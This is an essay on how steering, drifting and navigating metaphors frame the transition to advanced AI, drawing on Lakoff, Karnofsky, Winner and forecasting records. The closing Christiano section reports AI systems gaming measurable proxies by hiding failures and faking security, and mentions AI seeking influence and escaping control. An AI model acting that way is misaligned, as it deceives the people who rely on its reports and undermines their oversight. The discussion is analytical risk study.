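# Steering, drifting and navigating: how the transition to advanced AI is described, and the critiques

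## What the three framings are and how a metaphor carries assumptions

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The term includes superintelligence, which would far exceed people. The transition is the period in which people develop advanced AI and it comes to shape the economy, politics and the long-run future. Like the Industrial Revolution, it has no exact start or end. It may change who makes the decisions. The essay *The Choice Transition* lists several ways this could happen: AI could improve human foresight, make coordination easier or concentrate power, and AI agents could end up controlling some or all of the future.

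People who write about the transition to advanced AI often describe it as a journey in which humanity, aboard a ship, a bus or a rocket, steers, drifts or navigates. Each verb offers a framing, a way of describing a situation that emphasizes some features and leaves out others. Steering means deliberately changing the direction of events toward a preferred outcome. Drifting means moving toward outcomes no one chose, through inattention, competition or accumulated side effects. Navigating means finding a safe route past hazards under uncertainty, correcting course as information arrives.

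One boat can steer, drift and navigate in the same day. The crew is steering when it looks at the chart, decides it would rather land at a different port, and turns the wheel. The boat is drifting when everyone is below deck mending a sail, cooking or arguing about wages, and the wind and current carry it toward a coast that nobody picked. This can happen even if nobody is idle or foolish. The crew is navigating when it has to get through a reef and can't see the bottom well enough to fix the route in advance. One person calls out shallow water, another measures the depth, and the helmsman goes slowly and changes course with each report. By then the crew has stopped debating the port and wants to keep the hull whole.

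In the steering metaphor, failure means the boat arrives at the wrong place, while in the navigating metaphor it means the boat sinks on the way. Drifting is a condition rather than a skill, so writers tend to use it to describe the problem and steering or navigating to describe the solution.

The three framings overlap because they are patterns of usage found across many authors, and no single author defined them as a scheme. Holden Karnofsky's *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, which pictures the world as a ship, even defines steering as navigating to a better destination. Scholars who classify metaphors use other categories. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, sorted 685 metaphors from a research database into 49 frames, checking the result against 82 studies of political language. One frame is the journey, whose subtypes are the race, the quest and position in space. Stone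 could have filed the metaphor "future of a nation is the path of a boat" under journeys or vehicles, and chose journeys because movement and direction seemed most salient. Travel language is common in talk about AI. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, found four dominant frames in 300,000 words of it: the race, the journey, war and building. Public servants favoured the journey and spoke of making progress and navigating challenges, while industry speakers kept to the race.

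### Source, target and mapping

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave the best-known account of how such language works in *Metaphors We Live By* (2003, first published in 1980). They argue that people understand one kind of thing in terms of another, and that metaphorical language follows from this way of thinking. Lakoff set out the technical version in *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (1993), in which a metaphor maps a familiar thing, the source, onto the thing people are trying to understand, the target. The mapping is a set of correspondences between the two. In his main example, love as a journey, the lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to the vehicle, their common goals to destinations, and their difficulties to obstacles.

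The mapping transfers reasoning as well as vocabulary. When one lover tells the other "We're stuck", both know that travellers in a stuck vehicle can get it moving again, stay in it and give up on arriving, or leave it. Each option has a counterpart in the relationship, which neither lover has to explain.

An entailment is a conclusion that is true of the source and that the metaphor encourages people to draw about the target too. Lakoff and Johnson trace a chain of entailments from treating time as money. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable commodities, so English speakers budget their time, run out of it and thank others for it.

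Every metaphor also draws attention to some aspects of its subject and away from others. People who treat an argument as a war notice attack, defence and victory, but may overlook that their opponent is giving up time to try to reach a mutual understanding. Lakoff and Johnson imagine a culture that treats arguing as a dance, in which the participants aim for a balanced performance, and an outsider would hardly recognise it as arguing. Omissions are harder to spot when a metaphor is so common that people don't notice it. English speakers talk of putting ideas into words and getting them across, as though words were parcels, and so overlook how much the meaning of a sentence depends on who is speaking and to whom.

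Not everything in the source carries over. Someone who spends an hour badly cannot get it back, and there are no time banks. Lakoff explains such failures by the rule that the known structure of the target overrides the mapping. If Ann gives Bob a kick, nobody supposes that Bob still has the kick afterwards, because everyone knows that the action is over. This safeguard works badly for the transition to advanced AI, because people disagree about the structure of the target. Nobody has lived through such a transition, so a listener who hears that humanity is on a rocket has no settled knowledge with which to reject the conclusion that it cannot stop halfway.

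All three framings draw on metaphors already conventional in English. In what Lakoff calls the event structure metaphor, purposes are destinations, causes are forces, actions are self-propelled movements and difficulties are obstacles to movement. Steering relies on the idea that purposes are destinations. Drifting relies on the conventions that lack of purpose is lack of direction ("He is drifting aimlessly") and that outside events are large moving things, sometimes fluids ("the tide of events"). Navigating combines the idea that difficulties are obstacles with the convention that careful action is careful movement, as in "treading on thin ice".

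Lakoff also found that conventional mappings use general categories. Love is described as a vehicle, which can be a car, train, boat or plane, so a marriage can be "on the rocks" or "off the track". People talking about AI also switch between ships, buses and rockets. The choice still matters because each vehicle carries its own detailed assumptions. A bus has a driver, a brake and a door, while a rocket cannot pull over after launch.

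Even the verb used to describe the arrival of superintelligence makes a difference. English can treat time as an event moving toward people who stand still, as in "Christmas is coming," or as people moving across a fixed landscape, as in "We're coming up on Christmas." Saying that superintelligence is coming leaves nothing for anyone to steer, while saying that humanity is approaching it leaves room for a turn, though both phrasings omit that people would have to build it.

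Lakoff and Johnson base their theory mainly on examples of how people talk, and Stone cites scholars who find their catalogue of metaphors too simple, too Western or too dependent on intuition. An analysis of entailments can establish what a sentence implies to a reader, but experiments are needed to test whether metaphors change what individual readers think. The literature review *AI is Like…* argues that metaphors also affect policy agendas and how well laws work.

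### Five questions to put to a framing

Describing the transition to advanced AI as a journey raises five questions about who is travelling, who, if anyone, is in control, what is moving them, whether they can stop, and where, if anywhere, they are going. The table gives the answers each image suggests by default, though an author can change them by adding details.

| Question | Steering | Drifting | Navigating |
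|---|---|---|---|
| Who is aboard? | A crew that can settle on a port | Everyone, attentive or not | Everyone, exposed to the same hazards |
| Who holds the helm? | Someone with the power to turn | No one, or someone who is not using it | Someone skilled who has partial information |
| What supplies the motion? | An engine or sails, which the image takes for granted | Wind and current, standing for competition, inattention and side effects | The boat's own power, which the crew can raise or lower, along with currents it must allow for |
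| Can it stop? | The question seldom comes up, since a rudder works only while water flows past it | Only if someone drops an anchor or takes control | For a while; slowing down is good seamanship, but nobody wants to live on a reef |
| Is there a destination? | Yes, and the crew can change it | None that anyone chose, though the boat will end up somewhere | Safe water beyond the hazard, with the final port often left open |

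The steering metaphor can carry an assumption unnoticed. A rudder works only when the boat is moving through the water, so anyone who talks of steering AI also implies, probably without meaning to, that control requires continued movement. That assumption needs a separate argument when applied to a technology, because a government that forbids a project has a good deal of control over it even though the project is stopped.

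### An invented sentence

"We are drifting toward superintelligence and must take the helm." A politician or a newspaper columnist could say this, and many listeners would nod.

The people aboard are "we", presumably all of humanity. A crew shares the fate of its boat, so "we" suggests that everyone aboard wants the same thing. An investor in an AI company, a translator who may lose her work and a farmer in a country with no AI industry stand to gain and lose different things from the transition, and the metaphor makes those differences hard to see.

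Talk of taking the helm implies that there is a helm, that it is free and that it is within reach. All three assumptions can be challenged. A ship's wheel sits in one place and turns the whole ship, whereas companies, investors and governments each decide part of what happens in AI. *The Choice Transition* sets three conditions for deliberate steering to gain a lasting hold on history. Some agent or coalition with enough power must be farsighted enough to understand and shape new forces, must care significantly about long-term consequences, and must be able to coordinate on what it thinks good. According to the essay, the world falls far short on all three at the global scale. On that view, someone would have to build the helm before anyone could take it. Another critic might object that the helm is not free, because a small number of companies decide which systems to train and when, and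 anyone else would have to take it from them.

The word "drifting" implies that a current causes the motion, but AI development runs on salaries, chips, electricity and decisions to spend money. A closer match might be a steamship whose stokers keep shovelling coal because each is sure the others will not stop. A defender of "drifting" could fairly reply that, although every stoker chose to shovel, none chose where the ship is heading. The word fits the joint result much better than the individual acts.

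A speaker who describes the transition to advanced AI as steering talks about directing development but not about stopping it, so a listener who wants it to halt has to introduce that option.

Finally, the phrase "toward superintelligence" treats a possible technology as a destination, a place that exists whether or not anyone sails to it. The metaphor leaves open what the crew should do after taking the helm. One listener may hear a call to turn away from superintelligence for good, and another a call to reach it by a safer route under her own government's control, so both can agree with it while wanting different things.

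If a boat is drifting, it follows almost automatically that someone must take the helm, because an unattended boat near a coast is in danger and steering it nearly always helps. The same conclusion about AI needs separate premises. The speaker is literally claiming that companies are developing systems that could lead to superintelligence, that no body with authority over all of them decided that this should happen, and that some body should acquire such authority and use it. A person can accept the first two claims and reject the third, for instance because they fear what such a powerful body would do. The original sentence makes that position hard to state, since few people will argue for leaving a helm empty.

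### Three meanings of "steering"

Writers on AI use "steering" for people shaping history, for developers shaping a model's behaviour, and for an AI system's own power to bring about outcomes. The steering framing concerns only the first of these. Developers who steer a model through training, instructions or changes to its internal workings may have no view about where the world should go.

The AI's own steering is central to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement on the book's website, they divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Predictions can be scored objectively, for example by the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what then happened, and two forecasters with the same information tend to converge as they improve.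 Steering has what Yudkowsky and Soares call a free parameter, the destination. Two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite ends. The chess program Stockfish steers a board toward checkmate better than any person can, but that goal is separate from its skill at reaching it.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others without waste acts as though it had probabilities for its beliefs and a utility function, which describes how it trades outcomes off against one another. The theorem does not specify which outcomes the agent prefers. They therefore argue that more computing power and data may correct an AI's mistaken predictions but will not by themselves steer it toward the outcomes people want.

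A claim such as "AI will make steering easier" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that people will get better at choosing their future, that developers will get better at shaping their models, or that AI systems will get better at reaching whatever they aim for. The third could leave people less able to choose their future. *The Choice Transition* warns that AI systems may end up steering history "with or without our consent".

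## Steering: choosing a better direction for the world

Holden Karnofsky made a case for steering history in 2021, when he was helping to run the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* compares the world to a ship and describes five ways someone might try to improve life for the people aboard. Karnofsky wanted to explain why well-meaning people so often fail to see each other's good intentions.

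Rowers try to get the ship to its current destination faster by advancing science, technology and economic growth, without a specific plan for how people will use the results. Steerers anticipate where the world is heading and try to change the destination. Anchorers want to hold the ship in place or return to how things were a generation or two ago. People who work for equity want fairer relations among the passengers, for instance through redistribution. Mutineers object to the ship's whole power structure, so they care more about who runs it than where it goes. Karnofsky's main example of mutiny is opposition to capitalism.

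The ship metaphor does not favour any of the five approaches until someone specifies where the ship is heading and who decided that. Karnofsky draws on history to do this. Rowing seems to him to have made life better for most people over the past two centuries, though he doesn't know why and would not count on it if progress sped up dramatically. He credits equity with civil rights, social safety nets and foreign aid, and calls its record very good. He sees little value in anchoring, except as a demand that change come gradually enough for people to correct course. He is sceptical of mutiny because he has heard few specific proposals beyond abolishing private property. One reader objected that rowing looks much worse if farm animals count as passengers. Karnofsky replied that factory farming will probably follow the same path as air pollution, which grew worse and then better as countries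 became richer.

### One law, five roles

A law could require a company to put a new AI model through safety tests before releasing it, and let a regulator hold back a model that fails.

A rower worries first about delay. If the model would help chemists find new drugs, each month of testing postpones those drugs, so she may oppose the law or insist on a deadline for the testers. But she might support the law if she thinks one bad accident would turn the public against the technology for a decade.

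Steerers want to know which futures the tests make less likely. They care a good deal about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon and hardly at all about whether it gives rude answers. They also consider later models, because the law would create a trained staff of testers and a power to refuse models, and both would still exist when far more capable ones arrive.

An anchorer likes the law for the delay it causes. A determined anchorer would like a test that no model can pass, while a milder one would accept small steps between releases. Someone concerned with equity considers who gets hurt when a model fails, and asks for tests in the languages of poorer users and a fee that small firms can afford. A mutineer wants to know who writes the tests. If the companies do, she expects the law to strengthen their position, and she would rather take the models away from them.

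All five could vote for this law and still disagree about its details, such as what the tests should cover. That disagreement reveals much more about a person's role than the vote does.

### The case for steering

Karnofsky thinks steering is the least common of the five and says he is "very bullish" on it. His reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Some events that will shape the long-run future are now foreseeable.
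2. Those events will have lasting effects.
3. People who act beforehand can change how the events turn out.
4. Few people are trying to do so.

Steering fails unless the events are foreseeable, lasting and open to influence. How few people are working on it affects only how much one more person can contribute.

Karnofsky himself raises the main objection, that steering has an unimpressive record. He counts historical Communism, which aimed explicitly at a long-term utopia, as an embarrassment. He also knows of few, if any, people who anticipated a particular development more than 10 to 20 years away and intervened successfully. He concludes that most people have good reasons for being uninterested in steering.

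He replies that the ship's position has changed. In the past it was often on the open sea, where nobody could see far ahead and rowing worked better than steering. Now, he argues, it is close enough to particular obstacles and destinations for the crew to see them. He thought climate change and advanced AI were both highly likely this century, with consequences large enough to justify acting in advance. He adds that people who steer today forecast more rigorously than earlier visionaries did.

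People have also warned of disasters that did not happen. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and he later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". A sense that disaster is close is therefore weak evidence unless the people reporting it have some skill at prediction.

### Whether anyone can see far enough ahead

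Karnofsky looked for evidence of such skill in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). At his request, the research group Arb Research graded predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, leading science fiction writers in the decades around 1950. He chose them because readers remember them for their stories, so their fame owes little to lucky forecasts. Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of the writers' nonfiction. The graders marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. The table leaves out ambiguous predictions and those that looked less than 30 years ahead.

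| Writer | Correct, all predictions | Correct, technology only | Correct, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that land vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thinks the three writers together were mediocre as forecasters but far from clueless, and that Heinlein may have been guessing blindly.

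The meaning of a 44% score depends on how hard the predictions were, since anyone could score 100% by predicting that the sun will rise. Karnofsky acknowledges that no benchmark exists and that he judged difficulty by reading the predictions. His argument needs only a modest result, because forecasters who are right about half the dangers are still useful when those dangers are easy to avoid. They are less useful when avoiding a danger means giving up a valuable technology for years.

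The software engineer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, many of whose predictions were too vague to grade. Of those he could score, Michio Kaku got 3% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu blames their habit of applying one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. People with deep knowledge of their own field did better. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions about the software industry right, though most covered only the next five to ten years. Luu warns that he chose the good predictors from memory. He also thinks that people like Karnofsky make long-range forecasts using the failed futurists' methods and add probabilities afterwards.

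Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on the grader. Admirers credited him with 86% accuracy, while Luu scored the same list at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other projects that graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In the first, on predictions about 2009, hits and misses were about equal. In the second, on predictions about 2019, misses outnumbered hits by almost three to one.

Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why past forecasts teach us so little. In 1964, forecasters predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters seldom attached probabilities, and few studies allow a comparison with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend. Confidence matters because it determines how sharply to change course in response to a forecast. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*,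 a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, came true. Muehlhauser read the book as claiming 90 to 95% confidence and called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. Karnofsky answers that overconfident forecasters can still make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right.

Better-designed evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier work is often cited to claim that expert accuracy falls toward chance after about five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers picked things that seldom change, because nobody can reasonably expect a forecaster to name the American president 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would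 acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, the researchers called the specialists' success, which extended to 25 years, the surprise finding. This gives steerers some encouragement, though nuclear proliferation moves more slowly than AI.

*Futurism's Track Record*, a set of impressions from reading many old predictions, finds that futurists are fairly accurate about what will be technically feasible, though they tend to expect it too early. They show little ability to foresee its long-term social consequences. If that is right, the claim that advanced AI is coming is more reliable than any claim about how it will affect politics or work. Steering requires both kinds of prediction, because knowing that advanced AI is coming isn't enough to choose a better direction.

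### Whether the effects last

Karnofsky expects lasting effects because AI might become something like a new species more powerful than humans. If it does, handling its development well could prevent bad results that would otherwise last forever.

An event can be enormous without giving anyone a lasting influence over the future. Suppose a testing law keeps a dangerous model off the market for two years, and then a foreign rival releases one just like it. The law has a lasting effect only if the delay changes something that does not reverse, for example by giving engineers time to finish a safeguard that everyone then adopts. Someone who wants to steer therefore has to show both that the event matters and that their own contribution to it will last.

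For climate change, physics supports part of this argument, because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. The argument about advanced AI depends on how systems that nobody has built yet would behave, and on whether they could keep control once they had it. No record of past forecasts can settle these questions, so this premise has less direct evidence than the claim about foresight.

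### Whether early action works

For *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the research project AI Impacts searched history for efforts that resembled early work on AI safety. The problem had to be new, the prediction had to be complicated, and leading scientists had to be largely unconcerned. The remedy had to have few other uses, there had to be few chances to learn along the way, and the work had to begin at least 15 years before the expected event. The page lists four cases that fit fairly well. Three are efforts by the physicist Leó Szilárd, and the fourth is a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that may not have been an attempt to prevent anything.

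The list could be this short because early efforts fail or because people rarely make them. AI Impacts points out that only the first explanation would justify pessimism about AI safety.

Szilárd saw by 1934 that a nuclear chain reaction might power bombs thousands of times stronger than existing ones. That was 11 years before the first nuclear weapon and several years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret. It refused, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. Historians are unsure whether he meant to hide the technology or to interest the military in it. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 summary of a study Katja Grace did for it, the patent did neither.

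He had more success in 1939 and 1940, when he persuaded other physicists to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb. But the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and its publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes. According to MIRI's summary, this refusal largely ended Szilárd's effort. *Scientists with a secret*, published in Physics Today, instead describes a self-censorship that became fairly complete only in 1940, more than a year after the first concerted attempt. In both accounts, the secrecy came too late to keep governments from noticing fission. Grace judged that Szilárd probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

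Szilárd's case supports the claim about foresight much better than the claim about influence. He was right about the physics, the size of the explosion and its importance in a war with Germany, but one colleague's refusal undid much of his work. His experience is a discouraging precedent for steering plans that require everyone to cooperate.

The other standard example is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where about 150 scientists and physicians discussed experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, a committee had called for a pause, which researchers observed. According to an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, the conference then graded experiments by risk, keeping some off-limits and allowing others only once the means of containing them existed.

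Asilomar is hard to cite as a success of long-range steering because the feared dangers were near-term and turned out to be effectively nonexistent, according to MIRI's summary of Grace's study of the conference. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time. The conference did improve laboratory safety practices, and it plausibly averted regulation, which is a benefit only if the field was better off without it. It is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause their work temporarily, but it provides no evidence that they can anticipate dangers 20 years ahead.

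Karnofsky mentions other candidates people have suggested to him, including early action on the ozone layer and efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The ozone case is probably more encouraging. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants and spray-can gases could destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut them. But scientists could measure the gases and the ozone throughout, whereas AI Impacts was looking for efforts with little feedback.

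This is a reason to be careful about applying the record to AI at all. The cases that look hopeless are those where people made a single attempt, decades in advance, and got no feedback. A regulator who tests a model a month before its release has a much easier task, and learns from each release how to test the next. The poor record of long-range steering is therefore a reason to doubt a detailed plan for the world of 2060, but hardly a reason to doubt the testing law.

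### Whether few people steer

Karnofsky considers work to limit climate change the most mainstream example of steering. Because a great many people do this work, the claim that steering is scarce looks doubtful. He could answer that almost no other danger decades away attracts comparable effort.

Even if few people work on steering, that may be because they have overlooked it or because there is little to gain from it. Karnofsky says that people avoid steering mostly for good reasons, so his argument depends on the claim that conditions have changed and most people have not yet noticed.

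One of Karnofsky's readers asked why equity is not a form of steering, since the ship's present course leads to unequal outcomes and redistribution would turn it toward fairer ones. Another asked which category includes organisations that try only to reduce pain, including the pain of farm animals. Karnofsky placed them under equity and admitted that his wording had not made this clear. He suggested defining equity more broadly, as improving the day-to-day lives of those aboard, whatever the ship's direction and whoever decides it. A third reader thought that populist movements such as the Brexit campaign were a kind of mutiny, though driven more by grievance than by a plan.

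The categories overlap. Karnofsky writes that success in equity may also help with rowing and steering, if a more equal world grows faster and prepares better. He distinguishes equity from steering by its immediate aim, which is justice now rather than a better outcome of some particular future event. The civil rights movement is hard to classify this way, because its members wanted both immediate fair treatment and a different country for their grandchildren.

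How broadly steering is defined affects the argument for it. If the term covers everyone who tries to turn society toward a better future, steering is common and includes some of the greatest successes in modern history. Steering is rare and has a thin record if the term covers only people who prepare for a specific event decades away. Karnofsky consistently uses this narrow meaning, both when he calls steering neglected and when he calls its record poor. A defender who cites the successes of civil rights as evidence for steering is using the broad meaning, and so cannot also claim that few people try it.

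### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Steerers can propose something more modest than a perfect society, such as differential technological development. This policy speeds up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of favouring or opposing technology as a whole. Karnofsky lists it among the interests of longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the far future, and thinks few other people share this interest.

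Suppose a tool for designing dangerous viruses will arrive in ten years, and a system that can produce a new vaccine within weeks will arrive in twelve. For two years, an attacker could use the tool while nobody had the defence. If rowers double the speed of all research, the two arrive in five and six years, so the dangerous period shrinks to one year but begins five years sooner. If anchorers delay everything by three years, the two-year gap remains. If a steerer speeds up only the vaccine system by three years, or delays only the virus tool by three years, the vaccine system arrives a year before the virus tool.

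The scientists at Asilomar followed this logic when they delayed some experiments until containment was available. Szilárd tried to apply similar logic between countries. In 1939, while he was urging physicists to keep their results from Germany, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to alert him to the possibility of atomic bombs. The letter led to an advisory committee on uranium, but Grace doubts that the committee caused the American programme to accelerate later.

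The arithmetic is easy because the example labels each technology as protective or dangerous, but real technologies are often both. An attacker can learn from vaccine research how viruses evade immunity, and a method that makes an AI model better at following instructions prevents accidents but also makes the model more useful to a criminal. Anyone trying to steer has to predict social consequences to sort such cases in advance, and past futurists did this badly. The policy works best where the protective purpose is plain, as with a building designed to keep germs from escaping or a test that detects a dangerous ability. The testing law fits this pattern if someone develops adequate tests before the models that need them.

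### Power, steering and destination

The physicist Max Tegmark uses the image of a rocket, which he credits to Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. A successful flight needs power, steering and a destination. In the analogy, power is what AI systems can do, steering is people's ability to direct them, and the destination is the future people want to reach with them.

Karnofsky's use of "steering" includes choosing where to go. In the rocket image, steering is only the ability to get there, and the choice of destination is separate. A company whose models do exactly what it intends has solved its steering problem in this narrower sense, even if its goal is terrible or it hasn't thought about one. The testing law mostly concerns the narrower sense too, because testers can find out whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but not what the makers ought to intend.

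Replacing the ship with a rocket also makes rowing look worse. Faster rowing gets a ship to port sooner, and a mistake in its course is usually easy to correct, but extra thrust carries a badly guided rocket further off course before anyone can respond. The rocket comparison is less fatalistic before launch, because a crew that finds a fault in the guidance system can hold the countdown until engineers have fixed it.

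## Drifting: outcomes that nobody chose

In 1914 the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in effect that no one was steering his country. In *Drift and Mastery* he described a nation of villagers living among giant corporations and crowded cities, with habits of thought that suited neither. He thought older authorities no longer helped. According to *Walter Lippmann and the Roots of 20th Century Progressivism*, an essay on libertarianism.org, he described inherited certainties, including the sanctity of property and the patriarchal family, as "blasted".

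Lippmann used "drift" to mean living on without those certainties and putting nothing in their place. Mastery meant acting on conscious intention instead of blind striving, and he took science as its model. American Affairs describes mastery as the intelligent and purposeful use of a freedom that people already have. A year earlier, in *A Preface to Politics* (1913), Lippmann drew a similar contrast between the routineer, who keeps the existing machinery of government running, and the inventor, who treats it as a tool and remakes it.

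Lippmann's contrast between drift and mastery favors mastery from the start, because hardly anyone will defend drift. The Hedgehog Review (2014), marking the centenary of *Drift and Mastery*, observed that he could have contrasted mastery with liberty or spontaneous order instead. Lippmann also treated drift largely as a failure of will and education, which a better-informed public could presumably correct.

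### Winner on technological drift

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner finds a less personal cause of outcomes that nobody chose. He asks in what sense people choose the technical world they live in. His example is a badly built supertanker that breaks up and spreads oil over the beaches. Someone designed the ship, and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of them, but nobody chose the decades of technical and social change that made the accident possible. Winner remarks that most people do not remember being consulted about those changes.

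His best example comes from a small community, the Skolt Sámi reindeer herders of northern Finland, who began to replace skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles in the 1960s. A schoolteacher had brought the first one to the district for fishing trips. Snowmobiles let herders do the yearly roundup in one operation, so they stopped spending the winters close to their animals. The reindeer went wild, and after that only organised groups on snowmobiles could round them up. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost cash to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and eventually gave up herding. The society had been highly egalitarian, but it soon became clearly unequal.

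Winner uses the case to distinguish choosing from adapting. The Skolts chose a faster way to herd, and afterwards they mostly adapted to the conditions the snowmobile created.

Winner builds his picture of technological drift from cases like this. Many innovations are under way at once, each developed for narrow reasons, and they affect one another in ways that no person or institution anticipates. People control each device but not their combined effect. Winner prefers "drift" to "technological determinism", the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it, because he sees no law driving the process to a fixed end. He adopts the economist Robert Heilbroner's idea that the problem belongs to a particular period, in which people have released the forces of technical change but have only rudimentary means of guiding them.

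Democratic politics copes badly with drift. In the standard American theory, people notice a threat to their interests, organise and bargain. But with a new technology, they often realise what is at stake only after they have lost it, when they can do little but ask for compensation. Winner calls this "barndoor closure", after the farmer who shuts the barn door when the horses have gone.

Winner then divides "unintended consequences" into those nobody could have foreseen and those that were easy to foresee but that nobody limited. As an example of the first kind, Pascal, Leibniz and Babbage designed calculating machines with no idea what later generations would do with them. Winner also recalls a long line of thinkers, from Solon to Hannah Arendt, who doubted that anyone can tell what an action will lead to. City noise is an example of the second kind. Anyone could have noticed that cities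 were getting louder, and a city could have capped the noise before it became a danger to health. Winner thinks the same is often true of pollution, congestion and unemployment.

Winner argues that nobody acted because people who introduce a technology seldom plan to prevent its side effects. They even count on an invention to do more than its stated purpose, so a society that values progress avoids asking for the full results in advance and accepts bad surprises for the sake of good ones. Winner calls this a "voluntary determinism", in which people choose to drift because they expect to like where they end up.

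Winner's claim that precautions were virtually unheard of until recently is too strong, because American law had required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe since 1938. But this exception supports his larger point, since it shows that a society can ask about results in advance when it wants to. Many social scientists favoured technology assessment, in which experts study a technology's likely effects and alert the people it will affect. Winner had less faith in it because he thought people lacked a sense of direction more than they lacked data.

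In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner described people as sleepwalking, rather than drifting, through a process that remakes the conditions of their lives. He blamed this partly on the habit of thinking of a tool as something a person picks up, uses and puts down, which ignores how daily life changes around the tool. Unlike a boat carried by a current, a sleepwalker moves herself, so the new image places the cause in the people themselves. It also suggests that waking up would be enough, which would not have been true for the Skolts. Once the reindeer had gone wild, even a herder who understood the whole process could not catch them on skis.

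### Four mechanisms behind one word

Inattention is the simplest cause of drift. The first Skolts to buy snowmobiles were thinking about herding, and it was nobody's job to think about the other effects. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to sort referrals. The default settings also let it decline some, and for two years nobody checks how many. The remedy is to require someone to check, for instance through regular audits or an assessment before the purchase.

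Side effects can accumulate even when everyone is paying attention. Suppose junior lawyers across a country let AI systems write their first drafts. Each draft is good and saves an afternoon. Fifteen years later, few senior lawyers can tell a good draft from a bad one, because lawyers used to learn the difference by writing bad drafts themselves. An audit of any single office would have found nothing wrong. To prevent this, someone has to measure and limit how much drafting AI does across the profession, as governments do with fishing quotas, or make every trainee write some drafts unaided.

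Competition can trap people who see the whole problem clearly. Suppose two firms review contracts with AI systems, and each also pays lawyers to check the results. If both keep the lawyers, each firm earns 10 million a year. If only one drops them, it can cut its prices and earn 14 million, while its rival earns 4 million. If both drop them, mistakes drive clients away and each earns 7 million. Each firm earns more without the lawyers whatever its rival does (14 rather than 10, or 7 rather than 4), so both drop them and earn 7 million, although both would prefer 10. Warning the firms doesn't help, because they already know this. The remedy is a rule or an agreement that binds everyone, such as a fine of 5 million for dropping the lawyers. A firm that dropped them would then earn 9 million rather than 10, or 2 rather than 4. This is the only mechanism of drifting that people describe when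 they talk about an AI race.

Selection can change how an industry is run even if no manager changes their mind. Suppose managers in half of an industry, measured by firm size, insist on making the big decisions themselves, while managers in the other half hand them to AI systems. If the delegating firms grow by 10% a year and the others shrink by 10%, the delegating firms make up 88% of the industry after ten years. Persuading managers to keep control achieves little here, because the firms of those who agree are shrinking. To change the outcome, a government would have to change which firms do well, for example with liability rules that make bad automated decisions expensive.

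### Christiano: getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes two ways AI development could go wrong. In one, AI systems seek influence for themselves and may break away suddenly. In the other, under the heading "You get what you measure", a catastrophe builds up slowly, largely through side effects, without requiring any AI system that wants power.

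The slow scenario starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error isn't enough to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants, which requires understanding why a piece of advice is good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can easily measure and how well they can pursue other goals.

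Policing is one of Christiano's examples. Citizens want less crime, but a police force can more easily measure complaints and how safe people say they feel. At first, an AI system that improves those figures might also reduce crime. As it becomes more capable, it finds easier ways to improve them, such as hiding the force's failures, discouraging complaints and creating a false sense of security. People notice and correct the measures, which works for a while. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to correct unaided, so they hand that job to AI systems too, which again pursue something measurable. The same happens in companies, where the measure is profit, and in legislatures, where it is the appearance of solving problems.

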